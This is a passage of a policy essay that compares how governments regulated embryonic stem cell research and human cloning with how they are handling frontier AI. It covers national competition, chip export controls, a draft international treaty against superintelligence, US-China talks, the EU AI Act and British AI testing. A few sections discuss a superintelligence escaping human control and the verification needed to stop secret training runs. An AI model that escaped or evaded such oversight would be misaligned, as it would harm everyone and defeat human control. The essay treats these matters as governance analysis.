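Singapore set out to profit from other countries' restrictions. In 2000 its government chose to develop biomedical science as a major industry alongside electronics, chemicals and engineering. The country had no law on embryo research to repeal. The Bioethics Advisory Committee recommended permissive rules in 2002, and a large research campus called Biopolis opened the next year. Alan Colman, who had helped to clone Dolly the sheep in Scotland, moved to Singapore to join ES Cell International, a company that owned six of the stem cell lines eligible for American federal funding. The government still set limits, including a 2004 law that punishes reproductive cloning with up to ten years in prison.

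Aaron Levine, who studies stem cell policy, suggested in a Georgia Tech announcement that China and Singapore chose the field partly because the United States was moving "so tentatively". Scientists and officials in China, India and Brazil told another researcher much the same, according to Vakili and colleagues. Competition therefore widened the differences between national policies in these cases, since American restrictions gave Singapore a reason to be permissive but Singapore's example did not persuade Bush to lift them.

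The commercial results disappointed Singapore. ES Cell International stopped developing therapies in 2007 because its investors thought products were too far away.

South Korea concentrated its support on one scientist, Hwang Woo-suk, a veterinary researcher at Seoul National University. In 2004 he reported that his team had obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo, and in May 2005 he reported 11 more stem cell lines, each matched to a patient. The government named him the country's first "supreme scientist". Korea's first Bioethics and Safety Act, in force from January 2005, allowed research cloning aimed at rare or incurable diseases. It also let scientists continue existing cloning work if they had done it for at least three years and published on it, which favored Hwang's team.

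In November 2005 Hwang admitted that women in his laboratory had donated eggs and that a hospital had paid other donors. A university panel concluded in January 2006 that he had fabricated both results and had no cloned stem cell lines. The health ministry withdrew his permission to do the research that spring, and a court later gave him a suspended prison sentence for embezzlement and buying eggs illegally.

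The fraud made Korean rules stricter without ending research cloning. A 2008 revision of the Act required health checks for egg donors and limited how often a woman could donate. Regulators approved no new cloning project until 2009, and then none until 2016. The government had trusted its star scientist partly because it wanted to lead the field, and the embarrassment made later officials cautious.

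While people still believed Hwang's claims, they also worried Korea's rivals, which shows that a government can feel pressure from a lead that does not exist. Moon and Cho recall that the claims caused a stir among American scientists about US policy. Five days after Hwang's second paper appeared online, the House of Representatives passed its bill to fund newer stem cell lines. The House had already planned the vote, but supporters of the bill could point to Korea as proof that the United States was falling behind.

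### What did the American policy cost?

Researchers have compared embryonic stem cell research with other fields to estimate how much American scientists would have published if Bush had not limited federal funding in 2001. They usually use RNA interference (RNAi), a way of switching off genes. Scientists published the founding papers of both fields in 1998, but RNAi raised no similar moral objection.

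In *Identifying Under- and Overperforming Countries in Research*, Levine (2008) counted 1,112 papers that cited James Thomson's 1998 stem cell paper and assigned each to one country. He compared them with 1,951 papers that cited the founding RNAi paper and a control set of about 19,000 papers that cited 50 other important articles from 1998. By 2006, American scientists had produced 36% of the stem cell papers, 47% of the RNAi papers and 46% of the control set. By this measure, the United States underperformed more than any other country, although it still published the most.

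*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) also used citations but looked at changes over time. It used difference-in-differences, which estimates what would have happened without the policy from the growth of an unaffected field. Suppose that American papers building on RNAi discoveries doubled from 100 to 200, while those building on stem cell discoveries rose from 50 to 63. If the two fields would have grown equally fast without the policy, there should have been 100 stem cell papers, so American output was 37% below expectation. The actual estimate was a shortfall of 35 to 40%.

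Most of this loss came between 2001 and 2003. Scientists at elite American universities, who could find other money, recovered almost completely, but the country as a whole recovered less fully. *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization* (Huang and Jong, 2014) reports from the same study that American follow-on work fell by nearly 59% relative to foreign work in 2001–2003 and was still 29% lower in 2004–2007.

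Vakili and colleagues found no significant overall loss. They identified 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010, and American scientists contributed to 34% of them. In the same years, the American share was 34% for RNAi research and 29% for other stem cell research.

Moon and Cho explain part of the disagreement by dividing 993 papers into subfields. Bush's policy denied federal money for new lines, so it should have hurt derivation most. The American share of derivation papers fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 14% in 2002–2005, then rose to 27% in 2006–2008. The American share of papers on differentiation, in which stem cells turn into other kinds of cell, grew from 25% to 33% over the same years.

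The percentages for derivation depend on very few papers. American scientists contributed to two in the first period, five in the second and 30 in the third. At their usual share of the field, they would have contributed to about 11 in the second period, a shortfall of roughly six. The shortfall is statistically significant, but one productive laboratory could have changed the result.

| Study | What it counted | Years | Result for the United States |
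|---|---|---|---|
| Levine | Papers citing the first human embryonic stem cell paper | 1998–2006 | 36% of papers, against 46% in the control set |
| Furman and colleagues | Papers citing a core set of early stem cell papers | To 2007 | 35–40% below expectation, mostly in 2001–2003 |
| Moon and Cho | Papers on human embryonic stem cells, by subfield | 1998–2008 | Temporary fall in derivation, growth in other subfields |
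| Vakili and colleagues | Papers on human embryonic stem cells | 1999–2010 | 34% of papers, the same as for RNAi |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Studies that count citations include work in related fields and tend to find a loss, while studies that count papers about the cells themselves tend not to. A total up to 2010 would also barely show a sharp loss in 2002, because scientists published only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the first five years. Most of that total comes from the period after California and other states had started funding the research.

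American stem cell research probably suffered a setback for two or three years, then recovered substantially. *The race is on* found that American scientists' publication rate slowed again relative to other countries in 2008–2010. Bush's policy ended in the middle of that period, so growth abroad may explain the slowdown better than American restrictions do.

### What did a ban cost?

Countries with stricter laws fell further behind in human embryonic stem cell research. Vakili and colleagues classified ten countries as constrained, including Germany, Italy, France and Japan. Together these countries produced only 11% of research on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 28% of other stem cell research and 25% of RNAi research. Germany produced 4% of human embryonic stem cell research, half its share of other stem cell research.

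This classification is debatable, because Moon and Cho count Japan as permissive, but removing Japan makes little difference. The remaining nine countries produced about 7% of the embryonic work and 19% of other stem cell research, which is close to the ratio with Japan included. Xu and colleagues, using a different measure, also found that countries with more permissive rules focused more on human embryonic stem cells. Italy and Germany scored lowest, and South Korea and Australia scored highest.

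Simon Fink was more sceptical in *Ethics vs. Innovation*, his comparison of OECD countries. He attributed most of the gap in innovation to older differences between national research systems. He found that permissive laws did not automatically produce an innovative biotechnology industry, and he expected any effect of the law to appear only in the long term.

Levine's results support Fink for some countries. France and Japan published less than expected on RNAi as well as on stem cells, so their embryo rules cannot be the whole explanation. China published more than expected in both fields, probably because its research was growing quickly. A weak research system explains Germany less well, because it would have reduced the country's share of all stem cell research, and Germany did well except where the law restricted it.

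Uncertainty about future rules may have caused some of the damage that scientists blamed on strict ones. A scientist planning a career may avoid a field that parliament might ban, even if it never does. The countries that did best in Levine's comparison had mostly supported the research for years. Singapore's share of stem cell papers was 8.8 times its share of the control set, and Israel's was 6.5 times, though those multiples look so large partly because both countries are small. Several of the weakest performers had permissive laws by 2008, but only after long arguments. Switzerland, for example, underperformed although its voters had approved derivation in 2004.

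### Collaboration abroad

Scientists could avoid some restrictions by working with colleagues in other countries. About 70% of American papers on derivation had a foreign co-author, compared with 37% on differentiation and 23% on RNAi. Vakili and colleagues found that American embryonic stem cell researchers worked with partners in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in constrained ones, compared with 1.5 times as often for American researchers in the comparison fields.

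Some of this collaboration would have happened anyway. In *Globalization of Stem Cell Science*, Luo and Matthews (2013) examined 2,814 papers of all kinds on stem cells in leading journals. The share with authors from more than one country rose from 21% in 2000 to 36% in 2010, and the countries that worked together most in 2000 were mostly still doing so in 2010, despite their different laws. But the general rise in international collaboration doesn't explain why Americans preferred partners in permissive countries.

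Under Germany's original import law, a scientist there who merely advised foreign colleagues on new cell lines risked prosecution, Stafford reported in *Stem cell collaboration illegal*. About a year after the law took effect, Germany had approved only five import applications. Some people took this as a sign that leading scientists were moving their work abroad, Stafford wrote in *Stem cells trickle into Germany*. In 2008 parliament limited the penalties to work with cells inside Germany, which made collaboration with foreign colleagues safer without allowing anyone to destroy an embryo in Germany.

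Joint papers protected scientists' careers and their countries' publication counts. They probably also weakened the case for changing the law, since a minister could point out that the country's scientists were still publishing in the field. But a joint paper doesn't bring a new company or laboratory to a country with a ban.

### Did companies leave too?

Huang and Jong looked for commercial losses from the American policy. In 2002, American companies moved 26 new cell therapies into development and foreign companies moved 5. In 2005, American companies moved 10 and foreign companies moved 24, but American companies led again in 2006. Among projects begun in 2001–2003, 92% of the American ones failed, compared with 85% of the foreign ones.

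This evidence is weaker than it looks. The best American year came after Bush announced his policy, and American companies began 52 projects in 2001–2003, compared with 41 in the four years before. The gap in failure rates would disappear if two more of the 27 foreign projects had failed, although Huang and Jong found it significant after adjusting for differences between projects. More than 40% of the projects in their sample used patients' own cells, which the policy did not affect. Huang and Jong suggest that the policy discouraged investors from cell therapy in general. It may have, but biotechnology shares had also fallen heavily since 2000.

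Opponents of the research used the same slump to argue that permissive laws brought no prosperity. In *Human Cloning and Embryo Research*, the US Conference of Catholic Bishops pointed to the struggles of Geron, a Californian stem cell company whose shares had lost 98% of their value in three years, and PPL Therapeutics, the Scottish company that cloned Dolly. Both had worked under permissive laws. Their troubles don't show that the laws were useless, especially after a stock market crash, but they made it easier for a politician to doubt that the country would lose an industry if it banned the research.

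### When does a loss change the law?

Competition seems to change a law only if the economic loss is large, politicians can see it, and they blame the law for it. Even then, they may decide the moral principle is worth the loss.

The losses from embryo restrictions were rarely large. In 2012, when Bush's policy was no longer in force, NIH spent $146 million on human embryonic stem cells, about a tenth of its spending on all stem cell research. The losses were also hard to see. It took years of counting papers to show that the United States had fallen behind, and by then it was recovering. German politicians had less doubt about the cause, because their law forbade the missing research, but they still chose to change the cutoff date rather than the law on embryos.

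American states responded more strongly. A scientist can move from Ohio to California without leaving the country, and state politicians could present stem cell money as a way to attract talent. State governments provided about $250 million for the research in 2007. After that, publications grew quickly in the five states that had funded it first and fell in states that never funded it. California accounted for 30% of American papers. Competition changed state policy mostly by leading states to fund the research, and it did not lead the strictest states to repeal their laws.

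Competition also had more influence where no earlier law restricted the research. Singapore and South Korea could write their first rules with an industry in mind, whereas Germany already had its 1990 criminal law.

### The stakes are much larger for AI

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, but it is still about a thousand times the $3 billion that California's voters approved for stem cell research in 2004.

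The loss from restricting AI would also be easier to see. Companies report their spending every quarter, and testers publish rankings of new models within days of release. A president who stopped American companies from training larger models would soon see whether Chinese companies had passed them. Hwang's case suggests that even an exaggerated report of foreign progress could create pressure to relax the rules.

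It would still be hard to tell how much of a loss the law caused. A country may fall behind in AI because it lacks investors, cheap electricity or advanced chips. Europe had few frontier developers before it passed its AI Act in 2024, so the Act cannot explain most of the gap with the United States. Fink's warning about older differences between countries also applies to AI, but a company that wants looser rules has little reason to mention those differences.

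AI also has military value, which embryo research lacked. Governments want it for intelligence, cyberattacks and weapons. The White House titled its July 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*. A minister willing to lose some biotechnology companies to Singapore might still refuse to give up a military advantage over China.

These pressures are strongest in the United States and China, which have the most advanced developers. Most other countries have no frontier company to lose, so they could forbid training very large models and still buy access to foreign ones, much as German laboratories use imported cell lines. Such laws would be easy to pass but would restrict very little unless the country also controlled something foreign developers needed.

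### Restrictions aimed at a rival

Rivalry can also tighten rules, because a government can try to win by restricting the other side. American export controls on chips did not at first stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in data centres outside China. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

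The new rule could considerably slow some frontier development. The Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026). That is a longer delay than any existing American safety law is likely to cause, although the rule does not limit what American companies may build.

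Rivalry can lead a government to be permissive at home and restrictive abroad. Embryo regulation offers no real precedent for this. Germany banned the destruction of embryos because its legislators thought it wrong, and they did not try to stop British scientists from doing it. Forecasters who consider only whether rivalry makes governments stricter or looser would miss the important possibility that it does both.

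One country's restrictions can also encourage others to build their own industries. American limits on stem cell funding helped persuade other countries to invest, and chip controls give China a strong reason to develop better chips. On the other hand, officials who enforce chip controls learn where advanced chips are and who uses them. A government that later wanted to limit AI training at home would need much the same information, so controls adopted because of economic and military rivalry could make a future safety law easier to enforce.

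### Could a shared fear outweigh rivalry?

AI may not follow the usual logic of competition. A country that wins a race for stem cell treatments gains an industry, and its rival can buy the treatments. If a superintelligence escaped human control, the country that built it could lose as much as its rival. Both governments might therefore prefer a joint limit, even though each would like to win.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how worried two countries would have to be about losing control to keep an agreement to stop. Suppose a country gets 10 points for winning and −10 for losing, and both get −100 if control is lost. If both stop, each gets zero. If one stops and the other continues alone with a 5% risk of losing control, the country that continues can expect 4.5 points (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100), so it gains by breaking the agreement. At a 10% risk, it can expect −1 point (0.9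 × 10 − 0.1 × 100), so it does better to stop as well. The break-even risk is about 9%.

Even at 10%, neither country would want to stop alone. A country that did could expect −19 points, compared with −10 if both raced with equal chances of winning. Fear can therefore outweigh rivalry, but only if both governments consider the risk high and trust each other to stop. The real values are unknown, and a government that sees defeat by its rival as almost as bad as a loss of control would need to be far more worried before it agreed to stop.

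The American government does not seem that worried, judging by its science adviser's answer to Amodei and Altman at the Security Council. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in November (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026), but the new chip rule took effect the same month.

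## Why did a worldwide cloning ban fail, and what does that say about an AI treaty?

In 2001 almost no government wanted anyone to clone a child, but four years later the United Nations still had no treaty against it. It had adopted only a nonbinding declaration, which fewer than half of its members voted for. States that share a fear of frontier AI could likewise fail to agree on a treaty to limit it.

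### Four years of negotiation

Early in 2001 a few fertility doctors announced that they would clone babies. France and Germany responded by asking the UN General Assembly to negotiate a treaty against reproductive cloning, as *Consideration at the United Nations of an International Prohibition on the Cloning* (2007) recounts. They left out research cloning, which they knew states disagreed about, because they wanted the ban quickly. In December 2001 the Assembly set up a committee, open to every member state, to work out what the treaty should cover.

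The committee soon divided. The United States, Spain and others wanted the treaty to ban research cloning as well. They argued that banning only reproductive cloning would in effect approve of making embryos to destroy them. They also thought such a ban would be hard to enforce, since a doctor who could legally make a cloned embryo would only have to place it in a womb. In December 2002 a company linked to a religious sect announced the birth of a cloned girl, but it never offered proof, and the scare did not end the deadlock.

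By the autumn of 2003 there were two rival proposals. Costa Rica had drafted a treaty against all human cloning, and 45 states, including the United States, Italy and Spain, sponsored a resolution to negotiate a total ban. Belgium, Britain, China, Japan and ten others sponsored a resolution that would have banned reproductive cloning and let each state decide whether to ban, suspend or regulate research cloning. France and Germany sponsored neither, although a cloning treaty had been their idea. The German parliament had asked its government that February to seek a wider ban.

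Delegates never voted on either proposal. On 6 November 2003 Iran, acting for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the question for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. The General Assembly shortened the delay to one year that December, but the same two camps still disagreed in November 2004. Italy then proposed a declaration instead of a treaty.

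The declaration's main clause calls on states to ban all human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life. A government can read this as a call to ban all cloning, or only the kinds it considers incompatible with dignity. Russia's delegate voted for the text in committee but hoped states would still allow research cloning. Britain's delegate voted against it because others could read it as a call for a total ban. Belgium tried to replace the clause and lost by 55 votes to 52, with 42 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005).

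The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 members absent. The Washington Times (2005) reported that the American delegation had kept a low public profile but worked for the text behind the scenes. President Bush said the international community had "spoken clearly". That overstated the support, since only 44% of the members had voted in favour. Seven more delegations later said they had meant to vote in favour, which would have brought the share to 48%.

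### Votes that did not match the laws

A country's own rules on research cloning were a poor guide to its vote.

| Country | Research cloning at home in 2005 | Postponing the question, 2003 | The declaration, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Legal under licence | For | Against |
| China | Legal under guidelines | For | Against |
| South Korea | Legal for some diseases | For | Against |
| France | Banned | For | Against |
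| Canada | Banned | Abstained | Against |
| Norway | Banned | Against | Against |
| Germany | Banned | For | For |
| Italy | Banned | Against | For |
| United States | Legal in most states, without federal money | Against | For |

France, Canada and Norway all banned research cloning but voted against a declaration that asked other countries to do much the same. France's delegate could not support wording that others might interpret as a ban on research cloning. Norway's delegate saw no merit in a non-binding declaration. Spain, which had sponsored the total ban in 2003, voted against the declaration after the Socialists replaced its conservative government. Germany voted in favour, but its delegate said it was "not a day to celebrate".

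Many delegates objected to letting a UN vote settle a moral question for everyone. Singapore's delegate said that on such matters "no single State should be allowed to hold sway over other States". China's delegate wanted each country to follow its own ethical, cultural and religious principles.

### How the wider ban defeated the narrow one

The negotiators could end up with a narrow treaty against reproductive cloning, a total ban on human cloning, or no treaty. Britain, Belgium and China most wanted the narrow treaty, and preferred no treaty to a total ban. The United States and Costa Rica most wanted the total ban, and acted as if they preferred no treaty to the narrow one. So although everyone opposed cloning a child, neither proposal could have satisfied both groups.

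Some supporters of the total ban might eventually have accepted the narrow one. Either way, they had a reason to hold out, because the popular part of the treaty was their best leverage for winning the disputed part. They also lost little by waiting, because nobody was close to cloning a child.

Even if supporters of a total ban had won a vote, the treaty would have bound only the states that joined it. Britain, China and South Korea, where scientists were doing or planning the research, would have stayed out. The US Congress had reached the same deadlock over its own cloning bills, and American diplomats in effect brought that deadlock to the United Nations.

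### Two European compromises

A narrow ban did succeed in Europe. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its biomedicine convention for signature at Oviedo in 1997. The convention forbids making embryos for research, but requires only "adequate protection" for other embryos where national law allows research on them. A 1998 protocol bans creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. It leaves each state to define "human being", and the Netherlands declared that it took the term to mean someone who has been born.

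The protocol came into force in 2001, the year the UN talks began, and about two dozen countries have ratified it. Its drafters avoided the dispute over embryos by leaving the contested term undefined. But neither Britain nor Germany has signed the convention, which a state must do before it can join the protocol. Britain wanted more freedom for embryo research, and many Germans thought the convention gave too little protection to patients who could not consent to research. The compromise worked partly because the countries with the strongest objections could stay out.

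Every member of the European Union pays into its research budget, so a decision to fund stem cell research involves them all. In 2003 the Commission proposed paying scientists to derive stem cells from embryos created before a cutoff date, but ministers could not agree. In November 2005, seven governments asked for an end to funding. Together they had 109 of the 321 votes among EU ministers, and 90 were enough to block a decision. Italy's newly elected government withdrew its support for the request in the spring of 2006, which left the other six with 80 votes, too few to block.

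Germany accepted a compromise that July. The Commission promised not to pay for any work that destroyed embryos, including the derivation of new cell lines, but the EU could fund later research on the cells in countries that allowed it. Austria, Lithuania, Malta, Poland and Slovakia voted against the compromise and lost. Opponents later collected about 1.7 million signatures for One of Us, a petition to end all EU funding of work that involves destroying embryos. The Commission rejected the petition in 2014, and the European courts upheld its decision.

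EU ministers disagreed about embryos as deeply as UN delegates did. But the EU could outvote a minority, its budget had a deadline, and ministers could agree to fund some research steps and not others. At the UN, a delegation that disliked both texts could postpone the matter.

### Rules that spread without a treaty

The failure of the UN talks made little practical difference. Dozens of countries banned reproductive cloning on their own, and nobody has shown that a cloned child was ever born. The 14-day rule on embryo research also spread as countries copied each other.

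Both rules were easy to adopt because they stopped little research that scientists wanted to do or could do. Most cloned animal embryos died, and some of the animals that survived birth were abnormal, so hardly any serious scientist wanted to try the technique on people. The 14-day limit forbade experiments that nobody could yet do. Each government could also get most of what it wanted by acting alone. A British ban on cloning children protected people in Britain whatever Costa Rica did, so Britain didn't have to wait for a treaty.

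A state that fears superintelligence has a much stronger reason to want a treaty than it had with cloning, because it needs other states to stop too. If a superintelligence built abroad escaped human control, a country that had banned such systems at home would be in as much danger as any other. National laws can still deal with many other harms from AI, such as a company's misuse of personal data.

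### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for the United States and China to lead a coalition that would halt progress towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue, possibly for decades. The two countries would jointly run an executive council and press other states to join.

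The draft would prohibit training a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. Companies could not repeat some of the training they have already done, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need.

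To enforce these limits, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. An H100 can do roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at low precision. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the 10²⁴ ban but only a week to reach 10²². The chip limit would make a prohibited run very slow, but it wouldn't stop someone from secretly doing a run that needed approval.

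A limit on computation becomes less effective as algorithms improve, so the draft also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence or undermine verification. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, since developing a new algorithm doesn't require a large building full of chips. Members could impose sanctions on a state that refused to comply and, if necessary, disrupt its work.

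Scher and colleagues admit that governments lack the political will for their proposed agreement, that inspections could expose secrets, and that the United States would give up its lead. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Their plan has stages, but the full agreement resembles Costa Rica's draft more than the original French and German proposal, because it combines a widely shared aim with limits that many governments would reject.

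### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

The American and Chinese governments have so far agreed to much less. When President Trump visited China in May 2026, he and President Xi decided that their governments should discuss AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first discussion took place that September during trade talks, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

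Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments published nearly identical sentences, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The governments established a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. Neither text limits what anyone may build. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* judged that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

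The Chinese version refers to AI, while the American one refers to "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore about AI in general, not about machines that far exceed human ability. A treaty would have to define "Super Intelligence" more clearly than the UN defined "human life".

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" and talked about superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Thorbecke reported that China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control".

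The most specific promise came a day later from the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He told CNBC that both presidents wanted humans involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding.

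### Which AI ban could nearly every state accept?

A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons has the best chance of succeeding. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use them, and both governments said so publicly. Leaders have their own reasons to comply, since few would want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without them.

A ban on using AI to make biological weapons could also attract wide support. Almost every state has joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which outlaws the weapons themselves. But that convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme after joining it. Getting states to sign an AI ban would be easier than making sure they complied.

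A ban on uncontrollable superintelligence would be harder to draft than a ban on cloning a child, although nearly everyone opposes both outcomes. A cloning law can forbid placing the embryo in a womb and leave the laboratory work alone. Nobody has identified an equivalent step in AI development, before which a model is safe and after which it is uncontrollable. A law that prevents the outcome therefore has to restrict earlier work, such as large training runs, and governments disagree about those restrictions. Diplomats chose to tie the narrow cloning ban to a wider one, but a ban on superintelligence may be inseparable from wider limits on AI development.

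Governments can adopt the nuclear and biological bans without limiting training, and campaigners who insisted on combining the two would probably get neither. American delegates objected that the narrow cloning treaty would silently approve everything it left out. That objection is weaker here, because a rule about launching missiles does not imply that training larger models is safe. Governments might still use a small agreement as an excuse to do nothing more, but it could also lead to a bigger one. In 1985 states signed an ozone convention without binding limits, and two years later they agreed to cut the chemicals that deplete ozone.

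China might have its own reasons to connect the issues. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. That position fits badly with a council run by two countries. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the Shenzhen meeting also left the dispute over American chip controls unresolved. Chinese negotiators could ask for access to chips in return for limits on training.

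### Trust and verification

The cloning negotiators spent little time on inspections, although a secret cloning laboratory would have been easy to hide in an ordinary fertility clinic. They could do this because no state saw a decisive advantage in cloning, and a country that cheated would have appalled the others without making them less safe.

Large AI training runs are easier to detect than cloning because of the chips and electricity they need. But a government that believed its rival could gain military dominance by cheating would demand far more proof of compliance than a cloning treaty needed. It would also worry that inspectors might learn its secrets.

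Nuclear weapons are a closer precedent in this respect. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from them. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. According to one of the works Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and the non-proliferation treaty of 1968 became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to keep the weapons from spreading.

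An AI treaty would have to overcome a similar objection, but this time the leading country would have to give up its advantage. American officials show little interest in doing so. In the interview in which he praised the Shenzhen understanding, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

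## Do the same causes fit what states have done about frontier AI?

Without a treaty, limits on frontier AI have to come from national law, as limits on embryo research did. The history of embryo research regulation suggests five predictions about national AI laws, though each could be wrong.

- **Strict countries stay strict.** Germany and Italy should want tough AI rules too. This fails if their governments argue for looser ones.
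- **New rules extend old ones.** Governments should adapt laws they already have. This fails if they mostly build AI law from scratch.
- **A trusted regulator leads to licences.** A country with a respected expert body should let it approve projects one by one, as Britain did. This fails if such a country chooses a ban or leaves developers alone for many years.
- **Deadlock in Washington moves action to the states.** This fails if the states wait for Congress, or if Congress acts first.
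- **Early rules last.** This fails if governments repeal their first AI laws or empty them of content.

Nobody wrote these predictions down before the first AI laws passed, so this is a weaker test than a true forecast. Someone who already knows what happened can easily choose predictions that fit.

### Europe treats AI as a product

The European Union has the broadest law. Its AI Act of 2024 follows the EU's product safety rules, under which the maker of a lift or a medical device must show that the product meets requirements before selling it. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, and leaves most other software alone. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models such as GPT and Gemini after the Commission published its proposal in 2021.

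That chapter has applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to withdraw a model. But companies don't need permission to train a model, and the Act mostly does not cover research and testing before release. It limits which AI products companies may sell in Europe and how people may use them.

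In May 2026 the EU postponed many of its rules for high-risk uses of AI, to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to write them, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard.

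The same amendment also made the Act stricter by banning AI that makes intimate deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only given itself more time.

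### One law for Germany and Italy

The AI Act applies equally in Germany, Italy and Sweden, though of the three only Sweden lets scientists make embryos for research. Europe never had a common embryo law because the EU treaties leave that question to the member states, so the EU could argue only about related matters, such as its own research budget.

Companies sell AI across borders, so the EU could regulate it under its power over the single market, where no single government has a veto. The AI Act's preamble says that member states may not restrict the development, sale or use of AI systems unless the Act allows it. The German parliament would therefore have trouble restricting AI on its own in the way it restricted embryo research.

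The negotiating positions of the German and Italian governments give some indication of whether their citizens are stricter about AI than other Europeans, which the shared law can't show. In November 2023 Germany, Italy and France jointly opposed binding rules for the makers of general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. They wanted to protect European start-ups, above all Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. The European Parliament insisted on binding rules and largely got them.

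Italy has been tougher on particular uses. Its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023, and a law of September 2025 made harmful deepfakes punishable by up to five years in prison. But the law does not limit training or give developers any duties beyond those in the EU's AI Act.

### Britain has testers but no law

Britain was one of the first countries to test frontier models. In 2023 the government founded what is now the AI Security Institute, and companies let its scientists examine some models before release. In its 2024 manifesto the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It won the election that July but has not passed such a law.

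In October 2026 Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament that the government had been negotiating with the companies and with Washington to keep the institute's early access to models (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The institute was then testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The arrangement is weak because the government has to negotiate for access that companies can legally refuse.

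MPs from three parties made much the same complaint a month later. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that the institute is not a regulator and lists ten gaps in Britain's protection. For example, nobody can compel a developer to report an incident, and the government has no power to halt a dangerous model. The committee also wants controls on training and on what companies do with models before release, which would go further than the EU's Act.

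UK ministers have started with a bill that was already in Parliament, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates 2018 rules for essential services such as energy and water. The bill was before the House of Lords in October. On the 19th, the government tabled an amendment on AI security incidents, with regulations and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

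British ministers allowed stem cell research by regulation under the 1990 embryo Act. If the cyber clause becomes law, a future government could tighten the AI rules in a similar way, with one vote in each House.

### Deadlock in Congress

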